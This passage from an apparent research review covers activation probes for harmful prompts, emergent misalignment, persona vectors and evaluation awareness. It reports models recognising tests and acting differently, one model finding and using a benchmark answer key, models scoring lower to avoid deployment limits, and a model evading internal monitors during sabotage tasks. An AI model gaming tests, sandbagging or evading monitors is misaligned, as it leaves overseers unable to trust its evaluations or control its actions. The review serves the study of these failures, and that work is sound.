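|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
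| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The average fails on long prompts because harmless tokens dilute the score. If 980 tokens of code that contribute 0 each follow the 20 harmful tokens in the example, s falls from 3 to 0.06 and the probability falls from 88% to 28%. Taking the highest moving average avoids this, but a long prompt then has many more chances to set off a false alarm. The windowed probe, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments, computes a weighted average in every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It handled long prompts nearly as well as a probe trained on them, which cost 22 times as much to train.

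Multi-turn attacks remained difficult even though the training data included some, evidently because those examples did not represent the test conversations well enough. The moving-average probe missed few of these attacks but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues could fix the problem with length by redesigning the probe because they knew how the new inputs differed from the old ones, but they have no comparable fix for multi-turn attacks.

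A language model can also check prompts that the probe gives borderline scores. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8% of the prompts, the two together made fewer weighted errors than either alone, although the error bars were wide. This arrangement works only if the probe's errors have borderline scores, because an attack with a very low score never reaches the language model.

### From one set of problems to another

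Probes can also predict whether a model's answer will be right. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes on the first 128 tokens of a model's solutions to problems from the MATH collection to predict whether the finished solutions would be correct. A standard probe had an AUROC of 0.779 on new MATH problems. The same probe on the same model had an AUROC of only 0.630 on GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems.

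A different description of the activations carried over better. Bakker and Louizos picked 300 training problems as fixed reference points, called anchors. They joined the activations from all layers into one long list u and described each new example by its angle to the corresponding list v for each anchor:

angle = arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|))

A probe trained on these 300 angles had an AUROC of 0.818 on MATH and 0.753 on GSM8K. But the anchors did not help when the team trained probes to recognise unsafe replies and transferred them between two collections of prompts. The anchored probes averaged 0.779 and the standard ones 0.783.

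Angles also make it possible to use one model's probe on another. If two models store the same information along different axes, their activations differ, but the angles between examples can be the same. On MATH, probes transferred from other models reached an AUROC of 0.780, slightly below the 0.818 of anchored probes trained on the model itself. On GPT-OSS-20B, however, a transferred probe reached 0.524, close to guessing. A probe trained directly on that model's activations reached about 0.785, so the activations did contain the information, but the rule learned from the other models did not fit them. Discovering this required labelled solutions from GPT-OSS-20B.

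How well a probe transfers may also depend on distance from its training data. Probes for unsafe replies had an AUROC of 0.651 when moved to a new model and from BeaverTails, a curated collection, to real conversations in Toxic-chat. In the opposite direction, they reached 0.796. The Toxic-chat examples were further from the nearest BeaverTails anchor than the BeaverTails examples were from the nearest Toxic-chat anchor. Two directions are too few to establish a rule, but Bakker and Louizos suggest developing anchor distance into a warning that a transfer will fail.

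### An advantage that lasted through several shifts

Even a probe that gets worse on new inputs may still be better than the alternatives. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave language models a list that paired eight nouns with eight actions, then some distracting text, then a question about one of the nouns. They trained a probe to read the correct action from the activations and compared it with the model's answer:

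score = probe's confidence × (+1 if the probe and the answer agree, −1 if they disagree)

A high score suggests that the model's answer is right. If the probe is 90% confident in "carry", the score is 0.9 when the model answers "carry" and −0.9 when it answers "open". Across 16 models, this score predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.079 in AUROC. The probe's confidence alone gave almost no advantage (0.003), because the probe is often confident in the right answer when the model gives a wrong one.

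Ravulapalli and colleagues then froze the probes of six models and changed the words in the lists, the style of the distracting text, or its amount. The probes still outperformed the models' own confidence in all six models under each change, by an average of 0.100, compared with 0.120 on familiar inputs. When the team combined two changes, the probes kept their advantage in five models but did worse than the model's own confidence in the sixth, by 0.081 and 0.149.

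These figures are differences between two predictors, so they don't show how accurate the probe remained. On familiar inputs, the entropy of the model's answer probabilities was a better simple alternative than the model's confidence. It did nearly as well as the score, and the remaining difference of 0.025 could be due to chance. The task also stayed the same throughout, with one-word answers that were always in the prompt, whereas Gemini's multi-turn attacks are a much less orderly change.

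### Do sparse-autoencoder features help?

If each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary stood for one meaningful concept, a probe that used a few of them might ignore accidental patterns in its training data and work better on new data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on difficult probing tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* The features did better than ordinary methods on some data sets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. The features also seemed useful for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results.

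Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the same idea by trying to detect harmful intent in prompts from new sources. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, which is partly why the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

The dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn may contain the wrong concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. A dictionary can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without identifying the features that produced them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 2025 probing experiments, still describes work on better sparse autoencoders as reasonable.

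All these comparisons concern concepts for which researchers already had labelled examples. A dictionary could be more useful when nobody knows what to label.

### When narrow training has broad effects

The topic of the training data can be a poor guide to how fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour on other inputs. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 20% of the answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

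In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced emergent misalignment by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so the data a human reviewer is more likely to miss is at least as harmful.

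### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to forecast such changes from activations. They begin with a description of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic", and collect activations from replies that show it and replies that do not. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains:

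v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

To score a training example, they compare the answer y in the data with the answer y′ that the model would give to the same prompt x before training. If a(x, y) stands for the average activations over an answer:

score = v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

If the training answer lies at 5 along the vector and the model's own answer at 1, the score is 4. If both lie at 5, the score is 0, because the model already answers that way and would learn little from the example. A high average score over the data set suggests that fine-tuning will strengthen the trait.

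*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then shows the trait. But that movement is only known after training. The score could serve as a forecast if an additional assumption holds.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) start from a standard formula for how one training example affects a model's behaviour and simplify it to approximately the persona-vector score. One of the simplifications is to assume that the example's push on its own activations carries over unchanged to the activations on every other input. A developer who relies on the score is therefore assuming the generalisation they want to predict.

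The shortcut still works in some cases. Kowal and colleagues mixed harmless examples with an equal number of bad ones, such as insecure code or faulty mathematics, then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. The retrained models showed much less of the unwanted trait. The persona-vector score often worked about as well as the full calculation, and scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds instead of 1,161 seconds. The team's own, more elaborate method worked best.

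### Data that look alike to a persona vector

In a harder test of the scores, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers at five levels of wrongness. In mathematics, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. Misalignment was higher when the original model had given the training answers a low probability compared with the correct ones. This correlation was stronger than 0.8 in each of four subjects on one set of test questions, and stronger than 0.7 on another. The data's persona-vector scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulative traits also rose with the level of wrongness.

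The team then taught the model 12 false facts, using two kinds of data set for each. The first kind came from a model instructed to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. The second came from a model given a coherent story about a world in which the fact was true. The two kinds looked equally harmless, and a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any data set. Yet the first kind caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The two kinds had similar scores on all eight persona vectors, so the vectors could be used to detect that the data were false but not to predict how much misalignment they would cause.

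A probe for truthfulness predicted the damage better. The more strongly the probe still favoured the true fact after training, the more misaligned the model was, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on the two sets of questions. One fact, about Pluto, caused more misalignment than this pattern predicts. Because the probe reading comes from the fine-tuned model, it can help a developer decide whether to release the model but not whether to train it.

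Nadaf tried to use the first step of training to forecast how a Qwen model with 14 billion weights would change. For each of 75 groups of test questions, he calculated how far that step would shift the model towards a misaligned answer. The calculated shifts had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the shifts he later measured during training, but they mostly identify which questions are easy to shift. A first step on harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers even more than a first step on insecure code did.

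### A feature that rose before the test score

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause of emergent misalignment without choosing a trait in advance. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation rose most after harmful fine-tuning. They then steered the original model by adding each feature's direction to its activations, and kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and the misaligned models behaved better when steered away from it.

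The rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. Some of that success was to be expected, because the team had ranked the features by how much they rose in nine of the misaligned models. The results for mixed data are more informative. Misalignment appeared in the tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. At 5%, the tests showed no misalignment, but the feature had already risen substantially.

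A developer could treat this as an early warning that more data of the same kind will cause trouble. The model trained on 5% bad data may itself be harmless, or it may misbehave on inputs that the tests left out. A model trained to cheat on programming tasks supports the second possibility. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic-persona feature was more active than before training, and it was more deceptive in other tests. An unexpected problem would be harder to find. As Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out, they knew in advance which behaviour to look for and had questions that elicited it.

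### Removing the directions before they do harm

If a direction in the original model carries emergent misalignment, removing it during fine-tuning should prevent the effect. Nadaf tested this on the same Qwen model. He had the model read identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. Because the answers were identical, the difference had to come from the description. The main directions of difference overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. Nadaf fixed this set of directions, called a subspace, before any harmful fine-tuning.

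During fine-tuning on bad advice, he then removed the subspace from the activations h at every step. If the columns of U are the directions, perpendicular and of length 1, the new activations are:

h_new = h − UUᵀh

Removing the subspace from the fine-tuned model reduced the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

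This is strong evidence that the subspace matters in this model, but removing it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in the training data. The removal may have kept bad advice from spreading from one subject to others, or it may have prevented the model from imitating a reckless adviser at all. Removing the subspace after the model was already misaligned eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf studied a single model, and the random subspace he used for comparison probably carried less of the model's normal activity than the subspace he was testing.

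### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

A rate of zero on general questions can also be misleading. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reduced the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1% by fine-tuning it on just 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that similar remedies may leave the problem in place. They studied three of them:

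- mixing the harmful training data with harmless data;
- fine-tuning the model on good examples afterwards;
- inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training data that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally.

All three remedies could make a model look well behaved on standard tests while it remained misaligned in certain contexts, typically those that resembled the training data. There, it showed the same broad misalignment as a model that had received no remedy. For example, a model trained on insecure code might answer ordinary questions well but give malicious answers when the prompt is formatted like a programming task.

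The toxic-persona feature might reveal some of these cases, since its activation rose in OpenAI's study even when the training mixture was only 5% harmful data and the rest was harmless. But nobody checked whether those models misbehaved in special contexts. Measuring the feature only on general questions could also miss the problem if the feature activates only in those contexts. Developers can add test questions that imitate the format and subject of the fine-tuning data, although Dubiński and colleagues found with inoculation prompting that the triggering contexts can be hard to predict or list in advance.

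## Systems that recognise when they are being tested

If a misaligned model can tell tests from real use, every test it recognises leaves out the context that matters most, which is when the model takes the situation to be real use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The term means only that a model's replies or activations differ between tests and real use, or that the model can tell them apart when asked, and does not imply that the model is conscious.

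Developers can fix an ordinary distribution shift by adding the missing cases to their tests, such as questions about children's doses. When a model can recognise tests, the missing cases are those it does not consider tests, so adding another test that it recognises does not supply any of them.

Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in 1% of the conversations it identifies as tests and in 10% of all others. If evaluators test it on 1,000 conversations and it identifies all of them as tests, they will find dangerous advice in about 10 and report a rate of 1%. They will then expect dangerous advice in 500 of 50,000 real conversations, but if the assistant identifies none of those as tests, it will give dangerous advice in about 5,000. Testing 100,000 conversations instead of 1,000 would measure the 1% rate more precisely, but the evaluators would still underestimate the rate in real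 use.

Recognition is usually incomplete, and a model can also mistake real use for a test. If it recognises a share r of the test conversations and wrongly suspects a share f of the real ones, and the conversations are otherwise alike, the rates in per cent are:

rate in tests = 10 − 9r

rate in use = 10 − 9f

With r = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the rates are 2.8% and 9.1%. The error depends on the difference between r and f, so it is zero when the model classifies its situation as a test equally often in both settings.

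### How often models recognise tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. It gives three reasons for a broader "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour after it: many benchmarks don't measure the ability they claim to measure, good scores are a poor guide to real behaviour, and nobody can foresee every use. Some of the gap therefore has nothing to do with models recognising tests. In one study the report cites, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

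*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured recognition itself by asking 12 models to sort transcripts of tests and real conversations. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. These figures depend partly on the choice of transcripts. All the models rated real conversations with Claude as more natural than those with other assistants, so a model's score can partly reflect its response to an assistant's style rather than its ability to recognise tests. The scores also depend on the wording of the question. Using a set of questions chosen for one model lowered the AUROC of others by up to 0.08.

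A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, assuming that the models answer honestly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) counted how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test during simulated tasks that gave them a chance to sabotage AI safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

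Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, cite work in which Anthropic found signs of this recognition in a model's activations. The signs appeared in about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive actions, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations.

The newest system cards, which developers publish when they release a model, report similar findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its activations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines two behaviours that counting mentions of tests would not separate. "Metagaming" is reasoning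 about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, while "oversight gaming" is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, however, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated situational awareness, which includes recognising tests, as "weakly implausible". The strongest study found evidence against it, and two studies that supported it could not rule out memorisation. Most of the results above come from later models. Memorisation would also be a problem for someone measuring the gap between tests and use, since a model may treat a memorised test differently from a real request.

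### Whether recognition changes conduct

The most direct evidence comes from work that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published in September 2025. Training models not to act covertly reduced covert behaviour in tests, but it also made the models more aware of their situation, so the improvement might have come partly from recognising the tests. To check this, the researchers changed the models' reasoning. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed reasoning about the situation and fell when they added reasoning about being tested. Part of the measured improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

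Recognising a test can also distort measures of ability. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the unusually specific questions that it was taking a benchmark, worked out which one, and found and used the answer key. Such cases need not change the overall score much. When Anthropic later discovered three more unintended solutions and marked them wrong, the model's best single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

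A result from Astra's system card is harder to interpret. OpenAI hid an extra "flag", a string that counts as proof of a successful break-in, in the software that runs a hacking test. Astra never tried to take it, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in most runs. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. Astra also left the flag alone in the other runs, but it may have recognised the test in those runs without writing that down, since OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning.

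### Suppressing recognition inside the model

If recognition leaves no trace in the text, researchers can try to change it in the activations:

1. Find a direction that separates tests from real use, in the same way as a persona vector.
2. Run the safety test normally and record how often the model misbehaves.
3. Run it again while removing the direction or pushing the activations towards the real-use side.
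4. Compare the two rates.

Researchers can often distinguish tests from real use by examining a model's internal activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that simple probes could separate the two contexts and that current tests for deception may look artificial to models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) derived directions for six open models from 16 pairs of prompts that contrasted talking to a real user with talking to an AI evaluator. In every model, the direction at the best layer separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7.

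They then pushed the activations h of four models along the direction v, which has length 1:

h_new = h + αmv

Here m is the average size of the activations and α is the strength of the push. A negative α pushes towards "test", and at α = −0.5 the push is half the average size of the activations. A judge model rated from 0 to 3 how clearly each reply showed awareness of a test. Pushing towards "test" raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Pushing the other way did not consistently lower it, because the average was already close to zero without a push.

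The direction can therefore change what a model writes about tests, but it did not predict well when the model would write about them. Its correlation with the judge's ratings stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no better than that of random directions. The ratings also don't measure safety.

Anthropic has measured how models behave when their recognition of being tested is suppressed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes that model's system card, which reports that suppression led to "modest increases" in some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, and had limited effects elsewhere. The web page *Evaluation Awareness* summarises a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, in which cooperation with misuse also rose but deception and power-seeking changed little. Even with recognition suppressed, Mythos Preview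 misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression.

### What a change in conduct can prove

The direction may carry something besides recognition of tests. Anthropic suggested that Opus 4.6 might consider whether a request is a test as part of identifying misuse. Suppressing the direction would then weaken a safeguard that also works in real use, so the extra misbehaviour would not show how the model normally behaves there. Mowshowitz says this should be easy to test.

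One way to tell whether the direction carries test recognition or general caution is to apply the same suppression to harmful requests that the model does not take for tests. Suppose the model helps with 2% of harmful requests in tests it recognises, and suppression raises this to 6%. If suppression also raises the rate on requests it does not take for tests, say from 6% to 10%, the direction probably carries general caution. If that rate stays at 6%, test recognition is the better explanation.

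Suppression may also put the model into a state that never occurs in use. In experiments by Heidari and colleagues, strong pushes made Qwen3-32B return empty replies. Smaller disturbances are harder to notice, so researchers should also check that the model still does ordinary tasks well and that its altered activations stay within the range found in real conversations. Pushing equally hard along other directions shows how much of the change comes from the disturbance alone. The other directions should include some that matter to the model's normal activity, not just random ones.

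If behaviour does not change, the suppression may have failed. Mowshowitz reports that in Opus 4.6 it reduced stated recognition of tests more clearly than unstated recognition. Suppose suppression lowers the share of tests that the assistant in the first example recognises, but only from 80% to 75%. Dangerous advice should then rise from 2.8% to 3.25%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a test of 1,000 conversations.

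After suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested, researchers need to measure that recognition again using something other than the suppressed direction, such as a new probe on later layers. They can also try the procedure on a model trained to misbehave only when it does not recognise a test. If suppression fails to bring out the known misbehaviour, finding none in another model is weak evidence that there is none.

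### Which safety claims survive

Vishwarupe and colleagues ask what evaluators may still claim once they know that behaviour differs between tests and use. Their evaluation differential, ED, is the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in contexts like real use:

ED = P_T − P_D

In the first example, ED is 1% − 10%, or −9 percentage points. The paper proves that an average over both contexts cannot reveal ED. For example, if tests and use have equal weight, a model that always shows a behaviour in tests and never in use has an average of 50%, as does a model that shows it half the time in both. The first model has an ED of 100 points and the second has an ED of zero.

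They sort claims into four types:

| Type | Example | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | "The model can find this kind of security flaw." | The claim, for the conditions tested |
| Degraded | "The model gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations." | At most an upper or lower limit, if the direction of the difference is known |
| Inverted | "The rate in use is below 10%", when the true rate is higher | Only the result for test conditions |
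| Undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate ED | A weakened claim, until someone can |

In one example of an inverted claim, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the limit for real use is 10%. If ED is −20 points, meaning that the model schemes 20 percentage points more often in use than in tests, its rate in use is 25%, and it fails the requirement it seemed to meet. It is much safer to claim that a model can do something than that it cannot. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of ability after being told that high scores would restrict their deployment.

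Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose an audit called TRACE. The auditor writes down the exact claim, repeats the test tasks in contexts that resemble real use, and removes possible cues one at a time to see which change the behaviour. The auditor then publishes the original claim beside whatever version the evidence still supports. For the anti-scheming training, the supported claim is that it reduced covert behaviour under test conditions.

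ED is difficult to estimate because it includes P_D, which nobody knows before release. If the model also recognises the auditor's imitation of real use as a test, the two measured rates will be similar and a false claim will look stable. Under the proposal, auditors can call a claim undetermined if they can't build a defensible imitation, but they may not realise that the one they built has failed.

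### Realistic tests and data from use

More realistic simulations can remove some of the cues. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and working style of Claude Code, a programming assistant, and compared simulated sessions with real ones from their institute. On ordinary programming tasks, even the model best at telling them apart picked out the simulation only 62% of the time. But the models could still recognise the sabotage tests, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive, which a more realistic environment doesn't change. If such tasks would arouse the same suspicion in real use, r and f would rise together and the test would still be informative.

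Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, though they acknowledge that a model might attempt it only when very confident that nobody would notice. Their software could also go back and try a different approach when a model voiced suspicion. The final attempts therefore over-represent conversations in which the model voiced no suspicion, whether or not it had any.

Developers can instead have the new model continue real conversations, as OpenAI did for its GPT-5.4 forecasts. This keeps the users' real requests but also the earlier model's text. Even after Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of such conversations, the identity of the original model accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models.

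Using data from actual use avoids the need to simulate realistic conditions, but the data arrive only after release, and someone still has to notice the misbehaviour. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external work that involves tools, but found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. Uuk and colleagues write that researchers may be unable to create realistic conditions responsibly for the most dangerous behaviours.

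A limited release with close monitoring is a useful compromise for common, visible behaviours. If a test predicts dangerous advice in 1% of conversations but reviewers find it in 100 of 1,000 randomly sampled real conversations, the gap is obvious before most users have access. The same review would probably miss very rare behaviours and those that occur only in situations the first users don't encounter.
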